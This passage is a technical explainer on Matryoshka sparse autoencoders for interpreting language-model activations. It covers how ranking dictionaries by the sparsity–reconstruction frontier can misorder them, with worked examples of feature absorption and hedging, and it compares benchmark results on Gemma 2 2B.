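# Matryoshka sparse autoencoders: worse reconstruction, better downstream scores, and what this says about choosing dictionaries by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier

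## Sparse autoencoders, the sparsity–reconstruction frontier and nested dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. It approximates the activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, called its dictionary. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2024 and have mostly ranked them by the trade-off between how accurately they reconstruct the activity and how few directions they use at a time. Matryoshka SAEs, which appeared in December 2024, hold several smaller dictionaries inside the full one, like Russian dolls. They rank slightly lower on this trade-off but score higher on several tests of whether a dictionary isolates concepts that people can name.

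### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record these activations, but they are hard to interpret. Even a single neuron, which corresponds to one number in the list, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

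One hypothesis about its cause is superposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe how a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". With many more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that the interference stays small because only a few features are active on any one input. If this picture is right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and the task is to recover the list from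 the vectors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation did not fit this picture.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector. The encoder computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder adds the results back up into an approximation of x:

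x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned. The function σ sets most of the encoder's outputs to zero. In the earliest designs it was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of the code f(x) is called a latent. Its part of the encoder determines when it fires, and its column of the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

Suppose only three latents out of 65,536 fire on the token "Paris", with strengths 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Then x̂ is the vector b_dec plus 4.0 times the first latent's direction, 2.5 times the second's and 1.0 times the third's. The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks through the texts on which a latent fires and gives it a label such as "cities" or "French things".

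Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model in this way. Their training loss, which became the baseline for later work, has two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the active latents, weighted by the coefficient λ. Without this penalty, a wide dictionary could reconstruct x with hundreds of latents active at once, and a sum of that many terms is hardly easier to read than the raw vector.

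Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number changes in whole steps and gives training no gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of their strengths instead. This makes latents fire too weakly. For example, if a single latent's correct strength is 1 and λ is 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the strength at which the latent fires. The minimum is at f = 1/2, half the correct strength, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. This effect is called shrinkage, and removing it was the first motive for the newer designs.

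### L0, variance explained and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Lower means sparser, and most published work stays between about 20 and 200.

Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of a baseline that always outputs the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. Some papers instead report the ratio itself, calling it normalised mean squared error or fraction of variance unexplained. Variance explained counts all squared error equally, whether or not the language model uses the direction in which the error lies.

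Loss recovered brings the language model back in. The researcher runs the model, swaps the activation at one layer for the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers finish, and records the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, define the score as

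(H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H\* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Zeroing therefore scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The choice of zero point inflates the scores. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 12.5 with the activation zeroed, and 2.6 with the reconstruction. The score is (2.6 − 12.5)/(2.5 − 12.5), or 0.99, which looks nearly lossless. Yet a rise of 0.1 in the loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen by almost 10 per cent. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 2.7, would still score 0.98. The scores are so close because the zeroed model is so bad. Its loss of 12.5 is about what random guessing among 270,000 tokens would give.

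*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect at full size. Its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2 per cent on this measure when spliced into OpenAI's GPT-4, but the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper prefers this compute comparison as a measure. Other papers, including *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), report the plain increase in loss, which is 0.1 in the invented example. When comparing designs, a gap of one hundredth in loss recovered may therefore mean a sizeable gap in what the model can still predict.

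### How to read a frontier plot

To draw a design's sparsity–reconstruction frontier, a researcher fixes the dictionary size and trains SAEs at different sparsities, either by varying λ or, where the design allows it, by setting the number of active latents directly. Each SAE is one point on the plot, with L0 on the horizontal axis and variance explained or loss recovered on the vertical. The curve through the points normally rises to the right, because using more active latents improves reconstruction.

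A better design has a higher curve, which means better reconstruction at the same L0. It also means the design needs fewer active latents to reconstruct equally well. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make this case for their Gated SAE, which reaches comparable fidelity with about half as many active latents. Researchers call a design a Pareto improvement over another if its curve is higher along the whole length. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the desired L0.

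Comparisons of reconstruction error should hold dictionary size fixed, or at least take it into account. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary reaches a lower error more easily because its bottleneck is looser, so comparing errors between SAEs of different sizes is unfair. The ranking of SAEs can also depend on how reconstruction is measured. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compared its design with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. BatchTopK had a lower squared error at all three sparsities tested, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only at the sparsest.

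### How the frontier became the usual ranking

The designs that succeeded the ReLU SAE differ mainly in how they choose which latents fire, and the main evidence presented for each was a frontier plot. The Gated SAE of April 2024 uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to set their strengths. It applies the sparsity penalty only to the selection, which removes most of the shrinkage. TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models in June, has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. JumpReLU followed in July. It learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves those above it unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, it matched or beat both TopK and Gated SAEs at equal L0. In October, *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, justified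 its choice of TopK partly by its results on "canonical metrics such as the sparsity-fidelity trade-off".

Researchers often judged SAEs by this plot mainly because no list exists of the features that Gemma or GPT-4 really represents, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. Karvonen and colleagues give this lack of labels as the reason researchers optimise sparsity and fidelity instead. Measuring reconstruction requires no labels and little compute, and reconstruction is very nearly what the SAE is trained to do.

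The sparsity–reconstruction frontier also separates designs that human ratings, a more direct test of interpretability, do not. In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. The blind study of Gated SAEs could not establish whether their latents were more or less interpretable than the baseline's. Researchers used the frontier to choose between designs that raters could not distinguish, and they came to rely on it more. By December, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not test human interpretability at all, arguing that BatchTopK was similar enough to TopK for its latents to be about as interpretable.

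The researchers who developed these designs recognized that a better position on the frontier does not guarantee a more useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. Such an SAE could hold a latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly at an L0 of 1. It would rank first on any frontier plot, but it would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the principled evaluation of SAEs was still at an early stage and asked for measures closer to actual uses, such as tracing a model's circuits or controlling its behaviour.

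Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between designs. A necessary condition only sets a minimum, and nobody has said what that minimum is, while ranking SAEs by the frontier still gives credit for improvement beyond it.

### BatchTopK, the closest comparison

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens by pooling all the latent activations in a batch of n tokens, keeping the n × k largest, and zeroing the others.

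For example, with k = 2 and a batch of two tokens, the encoder might output 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on the first token and 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.8 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight values, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one, but the average is still two. In the SAEs that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the low counts were on the token that marks the start of a text, where there is little to represent.

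So during training, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, a single fixed threshold for all latents replaces BatchTopK. BatchTopK's inventors estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same arrangement, with a batch-wide budget during training and a global threshold in use.

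### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE keeps this encoder, this decoder and this way of choosing active latents. It changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and pick a series of increasing sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m₅, the last of which is the whole dictionary. The first m latents form a prefix, and each prefix has to reconstruct the input by itself. Write x̂ᵢ for the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents and the shared vector b_dec, with every later latent left out. The loss is the plain sum of the errors:

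L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖² + α L_aux

The last term is a small auxiliary loss, carried over from TopK, that revives latents which have stopped firing. For Gemma 2 2B the five prefixes contain 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Because the prefixes overlap, the earliest latents enter all five errors and the latest enter only one:

| Prefix (first m latents) | Latents it adds | Errors in which the added latents take part |
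|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

Training a Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes takes less computation than training five separate SAEs. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK selects once across all 65,536 latents, so no prefix has its own quota of active latents. The program then starts from b_dec, adds the contribution of the first 2,048 latents, records the error, adds the next 4,096, records the error again, and so on. Training takes roughly 50% longer than for a standard SAE.

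In an invented example, the five errors are 0.50, 0.42, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which sum to 1.92. Changing the dictionary so that a later latent represents part of what an early one did lowers the last error to 0.29 but raises the first to 0.55. Training an ordinary BatchTopK SAE favours this change because it uses the last error alone, while training a Matryoshka SAE discourages it because the sum rises to 1.96. Feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on the cases that a more specific latent now covers, is a change of this type. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which favours broad features early in the dictionary and narrow ones later.

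After training, the SAE no longer uses the nesting to compute its output. It applies its threshold, uses all 65,536 latents and produces one reconstruction, x̂₅. A user can cut the dictionary off at a shorter prefix, but the main benchmark comparisons use all of it. With the full dictionary, a Matryoshka SAE has the same structure and needs the same compute as a BatchTopK SAE of equal width, and only the learned weights differ. BatchTopK is the natural control because it is the special case with a single prefix, so any difference between the two should come from the nesting.

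Noa Nabeshima and the team of Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda developed the idea independently. They published it about a week apart in December 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Both chose the same name, after Matryoshka representation learning, an earlier method for training vectors whose first part is usable on its own. Nabeshima drew the prefix lengths at random for each batch, while the team fixed them in advance. The joint paper of March 2025 defines both versions and uses fixed prefixes for Gemma 2 2B, where they scored slightly better.

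### Which measure should decide?

A frontier plot measures only the error of x̂₅, which is the only reconstruction error BatchTopK is trained to minimize. The Matryoshka SAE is trained to minimize five reconstruction errors at once, so we would expect it to do somewhat worse on the frontier, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues write that they would have been surprised if it had not. The shortfall they measured is small, and the Matryoshka SAE does better on several tasks that require a concept to be represented by a few identifiable latents.

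When an SAE design loses on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier but wins on downstream tasks, there are arguments for letting either measure decide whether to use it. The frontier covers everything the SAE reconstructs and doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which concepts count, whereas tasks with labelled answers test only a small share of the latents in any dictionary. But the tasks are closer to what people want an SAE for, and a lookup table would get the highest possible score on the frontier.

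## Theory: why better reconstruction at fixed sparsity can mean worse features

An SAE can improve its position on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier by learning directions closer to the features the model represents, or by packing several features into one latent so that one active latent replaces two. These improvements can look the same on a frontier plot, which shows only the number of active latents and the size of the error. Researchers have described such packing as feature splitting, feature absorption and feature composition.

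### Splitting, absorption and composition

Suppose a language model represents both "punctuation mark" and "comma". A comma has both features, so an SAE with one latent for each needs two active latents on every comma. Alternatively, the SAE can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Each specific latent's direction then includes the general punctuation direction, so one active latent is enough. This arrangement, called feature splitting, reconstructs the activations equally well, but no latent fires on all punctuation marks.

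Researchers disagree about how much splitting matters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) argues that it is not necessarily a problem, since the split latents are still easy to identify and some uses call for the finer distinction. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because the language model may use the general concept, which is now missing from the dictionary. They cite Leask and colleagues' finding that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

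In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not fire on some examples of its feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent detects tokens that begin with S with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead.

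The model can still spell "short", and the researchers traced this ability to the "short" latent. Deleting it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. But when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along "starts with S", according to a separately trained linear classifier, deleting the latent had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the general feature on this token, where a cleaner dictionary would have used two latents. Such an exception is easy to miss because someone who reads the texts on which the "starts with S" latent fires will find words that start with S and no sign that "short" is absent.

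Feature composition affects features that are independent of each other, such as colours and shapes. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of 20 latents can describe a red triangle with two active latents, "red" and "triangle". A dictionary of 100 latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the sparsity penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the individual features. Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on artificial data and reported that SAEs did learn composed features. Their evidence is weaker than it first appeared, because one of them later accepted a reader's objection that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones. The incentive itself is not in doubt, because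 a composed latent can give the same reconstruction loss at a lower L0, as *Tree SAE* (2026) points out.

### A worked example with two features

A small invented example shows what absorption does to a frontier plot. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p represents a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c represents a child feature, such as "short". The parent occurs alone on 15% of inputs, where the activation is p, and with its child on 5%, where the activation is p + c. The child never occurs without the parent. On the remaining 80% of inputs the activation is zero. The bias b_dec is also zero.

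A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. Latent 1 adds p whenever the parent is present, and latent 2 adds c whenever the child is. The average number of active latents (L0) is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.25. In an absorbed dictionary, latent 1 adds p only when the parent is alone, and latent 2 adds p + c when both are present. Only one latent is active in either case, so L0 is 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.20. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

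Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove the general result for SAEs with the usual penalty on the strengths of the active latents. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On inputs with both features, latent 1 fires at strength 1 − δ, and latent 2 makes up the difference by adding c + δp. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the penalty changes. Its average size, before multiplying by λ, is

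p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone. With the numbers above, this falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as δ rises, so training moves towards full absorption. The proof allows latent 2's direction to grow to a length of √2. Many SAEs keep all directions at length 1, in which case latent 2 has to fire at strength √2 instead. The penalty then falls only to about 0.22, but absorption still pays.

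Trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. The same researchers trained an SAE with four latents on data generated from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, absorption was only partial. The parent's latent still fired on inputs with both features, but when both had full strength, it fired at 0.22 instead of 1.

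TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their fixed budget of active latents has a similar effect. Suppose the budget in the invented example is an average of 0.20 active latents per input. The absorbed dictionary fits within it and has no error. The faithful one needs 0.25, so it has to drop some latent activations, for instance by leaving the child's latent inactive. It then misses c, which has a squared length of 1, on 5% of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.05. The average squared norm of the input activations is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25, so the faithful dictionary leaves 20% of it unexplained.

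The absorbed dictionary reconstructs better at every budget below 0.25, and the two are equal at 0.25 and above. Anyone choosing by the frontier would therefore pick the absorbed dictionary, although its parent latent fails to fire on a quarter of the inputs where the parent occurs. Comparing only dictionaries of the same size would not prevent this, because both have two latents.

The names "faithful" and "absorbed" arguably assume the answer. The child never occurs alone in this data, so nothing in the activations shows that c is a feature in its own right and p + c is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. In the example, p and c are the true features by stipulation. For a real model, the evidence has to come from how the model uses its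 activations, as with the deletion test on "short". If the activations alone cannot show which dictionary is right, the sparsity–reconstruction frontier cannot either, because it measures only how sparsely and accurately a dictionary reproduces them.

### What the nested loss changes

Now suppose the SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with two prefixes, one containing only latent 1 and the other containing both latents, and the budget is 0.25. The loss is the sum of the two prefixes' reconstruction errors.

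With the faithful dictionary, latent 1 alone reconstructs the parent everywhere and misses only c, which is present on 5% of inputs, for an error of 0.050. The full dictionary has no error, so the sum is 0.050. With the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 is inactive when both features are present, so the first prefix misses all of p + c. The squared length of p + c is 2, so the error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.100, and the full dictionary again adds none. Putting the other latent first would raise the error to 0.150. At this budget, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE loss is zero for both dictionaries, but the nested loss is twice as high for the absorbed one.

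*HiPACE* (2026) analyses the effect of nesting using a penalty λ for each active latent. In its model, several children can occur together with one parent, and each child adds a component of squared length α². If the first latent already represents the parent, firing a child's latent reduces the total loss only when λ is below α². For an ordinary SAE, the threshold is α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of children present. At that penalty, firing k latents that each include the parent's direction gives the same total loss as firing the parent's latent alone and accepting the error. Nesting therefore lowers the threshold by α²/(k − 1). With α² = 1 and two children present, it falls from 2 to 1.

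The argument also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the first latent points exactly along the parent. But the average input in the paper's model also contains a component of every child, so the first latent could reduce its error by tilting towards them, as it does in the two-feature example.

### Hedging, the price of nesting

Let latent 1 add p + tc instead of p, still at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. When the parent is alone, latent 1 now adds an unwanted tc, for a squared error of t². Both prefixes have this error, because latent 2 is silent on these inputs. When the child is present too, the first prefix misses only (1 − t)c instead of c, and in the full dictionary latent 2 supplies the rest. The nested loss is therefore

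2 × 0.15 × t² + 0.05 × (1 − t)²

At t = 0, this equals 0.050, the value for the faithful dictionary. Its minimum is about 0.043, at t = 1/7. So a parent latent that contains some of the child has a lower nested loss than the correct one.

| Dictionary | L0 | Error of latent 1 alone | Error of both latents | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Absorbed | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
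| Parent tilted by 1/7 of the child | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this failure. A latent hedges when the SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, and the latent for one feature mixes in some of the other. In the example, some hedging reduces reconstruction error however rarely the child occurs, because a very small tilt t removes error in proportion to t and adds error only in proportion to t². The best tilt gets smaller as the child becomes rarer, but it is never zero.

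Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated hedging with a single-latent SAE on data with two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched one of them exactly. When the second feature (the child) could occur only with the first (its parent), the latent pointed mostly along the parent but included about a quarter as much of the child. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. Adding a second latent let the SAE recover both features when they were merely correlated, but for a parent and child it makes absorption possible instead.

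Their general account is that pressure for sparsity causes absorption, while the squared reconstruction error causes hedging:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Effect on the general latent | It stops firing on some cases | Its direction includes part of another feature |
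| Gets worse with | A wider dictionary | A narrower dictionary |

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They compared each extended SAE with a copy given the same further training without new latents, and subtracted the change expected from random directions. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet files in web pages removed a component from an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute mainly used to link to such files. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell with width and was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but every SAE showed some, even at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

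Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, because each early prefix of a Matryoshka SAE works like a narrow SAE. The smallest prefix in the main Gemma 2 2B experiments has 2,048 latents, well inside the range where they found severe hedging. But a prefix should hedge less than a separate SAE of the same size, because its latents are also trained to reduce the larger prefixes' errors. In the invented example, the best tilt for a single latent trained alone is 1/4, and adding the full dictionary's error to the loss reduces it to 1/7. Absorption and hedging change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so the same researchers reweighted the prefixes to make the two effects partly cancel.

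Hedging makes it harder to interpret a Matryoshka SAE's position on the frontier. With the tilted parent, the full dictionary has an error of 0.003 (1.2% of the squared norm) at L0 0.25, where the faithful and absorbed dictionaries both have zero error. At lower L0, the faithful dictionary also reconstructs worse than the absorbed one because it needs more active latents. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore reconstruct slightly worse partly because it keeps general features intact and partly because it blurs them, and the size of the shortfall doesn't show how much each contributes.

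At an L0 budget of 0.20, the faithful dictionary, with the child's latent silent, has the same nested loss as the absorbed one, 0.100. A dictionary with the parent tilted by 1/4 and the child's latent again silent has a lower loss, 0.075. So nesting alone cannot make up for an L0 that is too low for the data. Experiments on synthetic data have examined this problem directly.

### The limit of an infinitely wide dictionary

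Latents can combine more than two features. A dictionary with latents for "red triangle" and "blue square" can also learn one for "large red triangle in the top left corner", and each feature added to the combination means one fewer active latent. In the limit, the dictionary becomes Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide lookup table, which Karvonen and colleagues also discuss.

The absorbed dictionary in the two-feature example is a lookup table, because each of the two possible non-zero activations, p and p + c, has its own latent. No real dictionary could do this for whole activations. Even if features could only be on or off, 65,536 latents would cover every combination of only 16 features. But a dictionary of that size has room for small tables for a few features that often occur together, such as a first letter and a common word. Giving these combinations their own latents also reduces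 the number of active latents the most.

We can infer little about SAEs of ordinary size from the infinite case, and comparing only SAEs of equal width would exclude it. The two-feature example is the stronger objection to ranking SAEs by the frontier because it needs no extra latents.

### When the frontier gives the wrong order

These arguments prove that the frontier can misrank dictionaries. When two dictionaries have the same width and L0, the one with the wrong features can have the lower error. Measuring the error more precisely or on more text would not change the ranking, because the errors in the example are already exact.

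They do not show how often this happens. The frontier can misrank dictionaries only if some features imply others or often occur together, and the budget is too small to represent them separately. The first condition surely holds in language, where, for example, the word "short" always starts with S. The second is plausible for SAEs in use, because Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

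But the designs must also differ in how much they absorb or compose. If two designs absorb equally, the one with the lower error may well have the better features, and the frontier would then rank them correctly. Finding absorption everywhere does not show that the designs differ, because it could be equally common in all those that researchers have ranked by the frontier. Worse reconstruction at the same sparsity is not a sign of better features either, since a badly trained SAE would also have it. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to test the latents themselves.

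## Benchmark comparisons on language models

Two papers from 2025 tested the latents of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs. Karvonen and colleagues ranked all seven designs with SAEBench, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard benchmark for SAEs. The two 2025 papers use the same baseline SAEs and the same tests, and share two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, so they are not independent confirmations.

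### Seven designs trained on the same text

The SAEs in the main comparison have 65,536 latents and are trained on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE is compared with ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, and with P-annealing, a variant of the ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty moves closer to a count of active latents during training. All of them were trained on the same 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs therefore differ only in the nested loss and in random variation between training runs.

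A Matryoshka SAE takes more computation and time to train than a BatchTopK SAE on the same data because of its nested loss. A BatchTopK SAE could use the extra time to process more text, but this would probably not close the gap on absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained four designs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that more data did not systematically reduce absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Karvonen and colleagues added an L0 of 640, two smaller dictionary sizes and a second language model, Pythia-160M. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in their suite, one for each combination of seven designs, three sizes, two models and six sparsities. With only one SAE per combination, a difference at a single L0 could be due to chance, which is partly why Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs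 across a range of L0 values. They focus on the 65,536-latent SAEs, where the designs differ most clearly.

### The cost in reconstruction

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK SAE explains 72%. This leaves 30% and 28% unexplained, so the Matryoshka SAE has about 7% more squared error. Bussmann and colleagues found that it reconstructs slightly worse than BatchTopK at every L0 they tested.

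They also put each reconstruction back into the language model and measured the next-token loss. The gap between the two designs narrows as L0 grows, and at the larger values they do about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in loss recovered. Below an L0 of 100, their ranking from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs score about the same, and only P-annealing and ReLU remain clearly behind.

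The deficit is therefore clearer in variance explained than in loss recovered. Someone choosing an SAE by loss recovered would prefer four other designs, including the older Gated SAE, to the Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 40, but would have little reason to prefer any of those four at an L0 of 160.

### Absorption on first letters

The absorption test uses spelling because anyone can check which letter a token starts with. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it from the original test by Chanin and colleagues. Their version has four steps:

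1. Collect the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and set aside a fifth of them for testing.
2. For each letter, train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. Its weights give a direction for "starts with S".
3. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter. The first is the latent that does best alone in sparse probing. A further latent joins it only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
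4. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, measure how much of the letter's direction the main latents add to the reconstruction and how much other latents add.

If the main latents add m and the others add a, the token's absorption score is

a / (a + m)

The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the activation's component along the letter's direction. For example, suppose the activation on "short" has a component of 5 along the S direction. If the "starts with S" latent adds 1 to that component and the "short" latent adds 3, the score is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The SAE's overall score is the average across tokens.

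The original test was stricter. It counted a token as a case of absorption only if all the main latents were inactive and deleting one other latent damaged the model's spelling far more than deleting any other. This missed cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature, so Chanin and colleagues thought their figures were probably too low. Their test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. SAEBench's version catches partial and shared absorption and works at any layer. But it no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbed component, and with its default settings, any other latent that adds even slightly to the letter's direction counts as absorbing.

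At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. They describe the measure much like the original test, in which a letter's main latents fail to fire and token-specific latents take over. If they used that test, BatchTopK absorbs the letter on about half of the tokens whose first letter the probe can identify. On SAEBench's graded score, 0.49 would mean that other latents supply about half of the letter's direction on average. Either way, someone relying on the BatchTopK SAE's letter latents would miss a great deal. The Matryoshka SAE also needs only one main latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needs three.

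The team's earlier forum post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), had found a similar difference at layer 8, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, where the rates were about 0.03 and 0.29. This roughly tenfold difference is far too large to attribute to small random variation in training. The theory of the nested loss predicts such a difference for a feature like "starts with S", which many narrower features imply.

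First letters are only 26 concepts, all about spelling, but Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from outside spelling, using a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and kept a general latent for female words without such gaps. The example makes it more plausible that the effect extends to meaning, but doesn't show how often it occurs.

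### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether the SAE has a latent that tracks a labelled concept. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the researchers run 4,000 training texts of up to 128 tokens through the SAE and average each latent's activation over each text. They select the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. Then they train a logistic regression on those k averages and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. The main results use k = 1, so the classifier uses a single latent.

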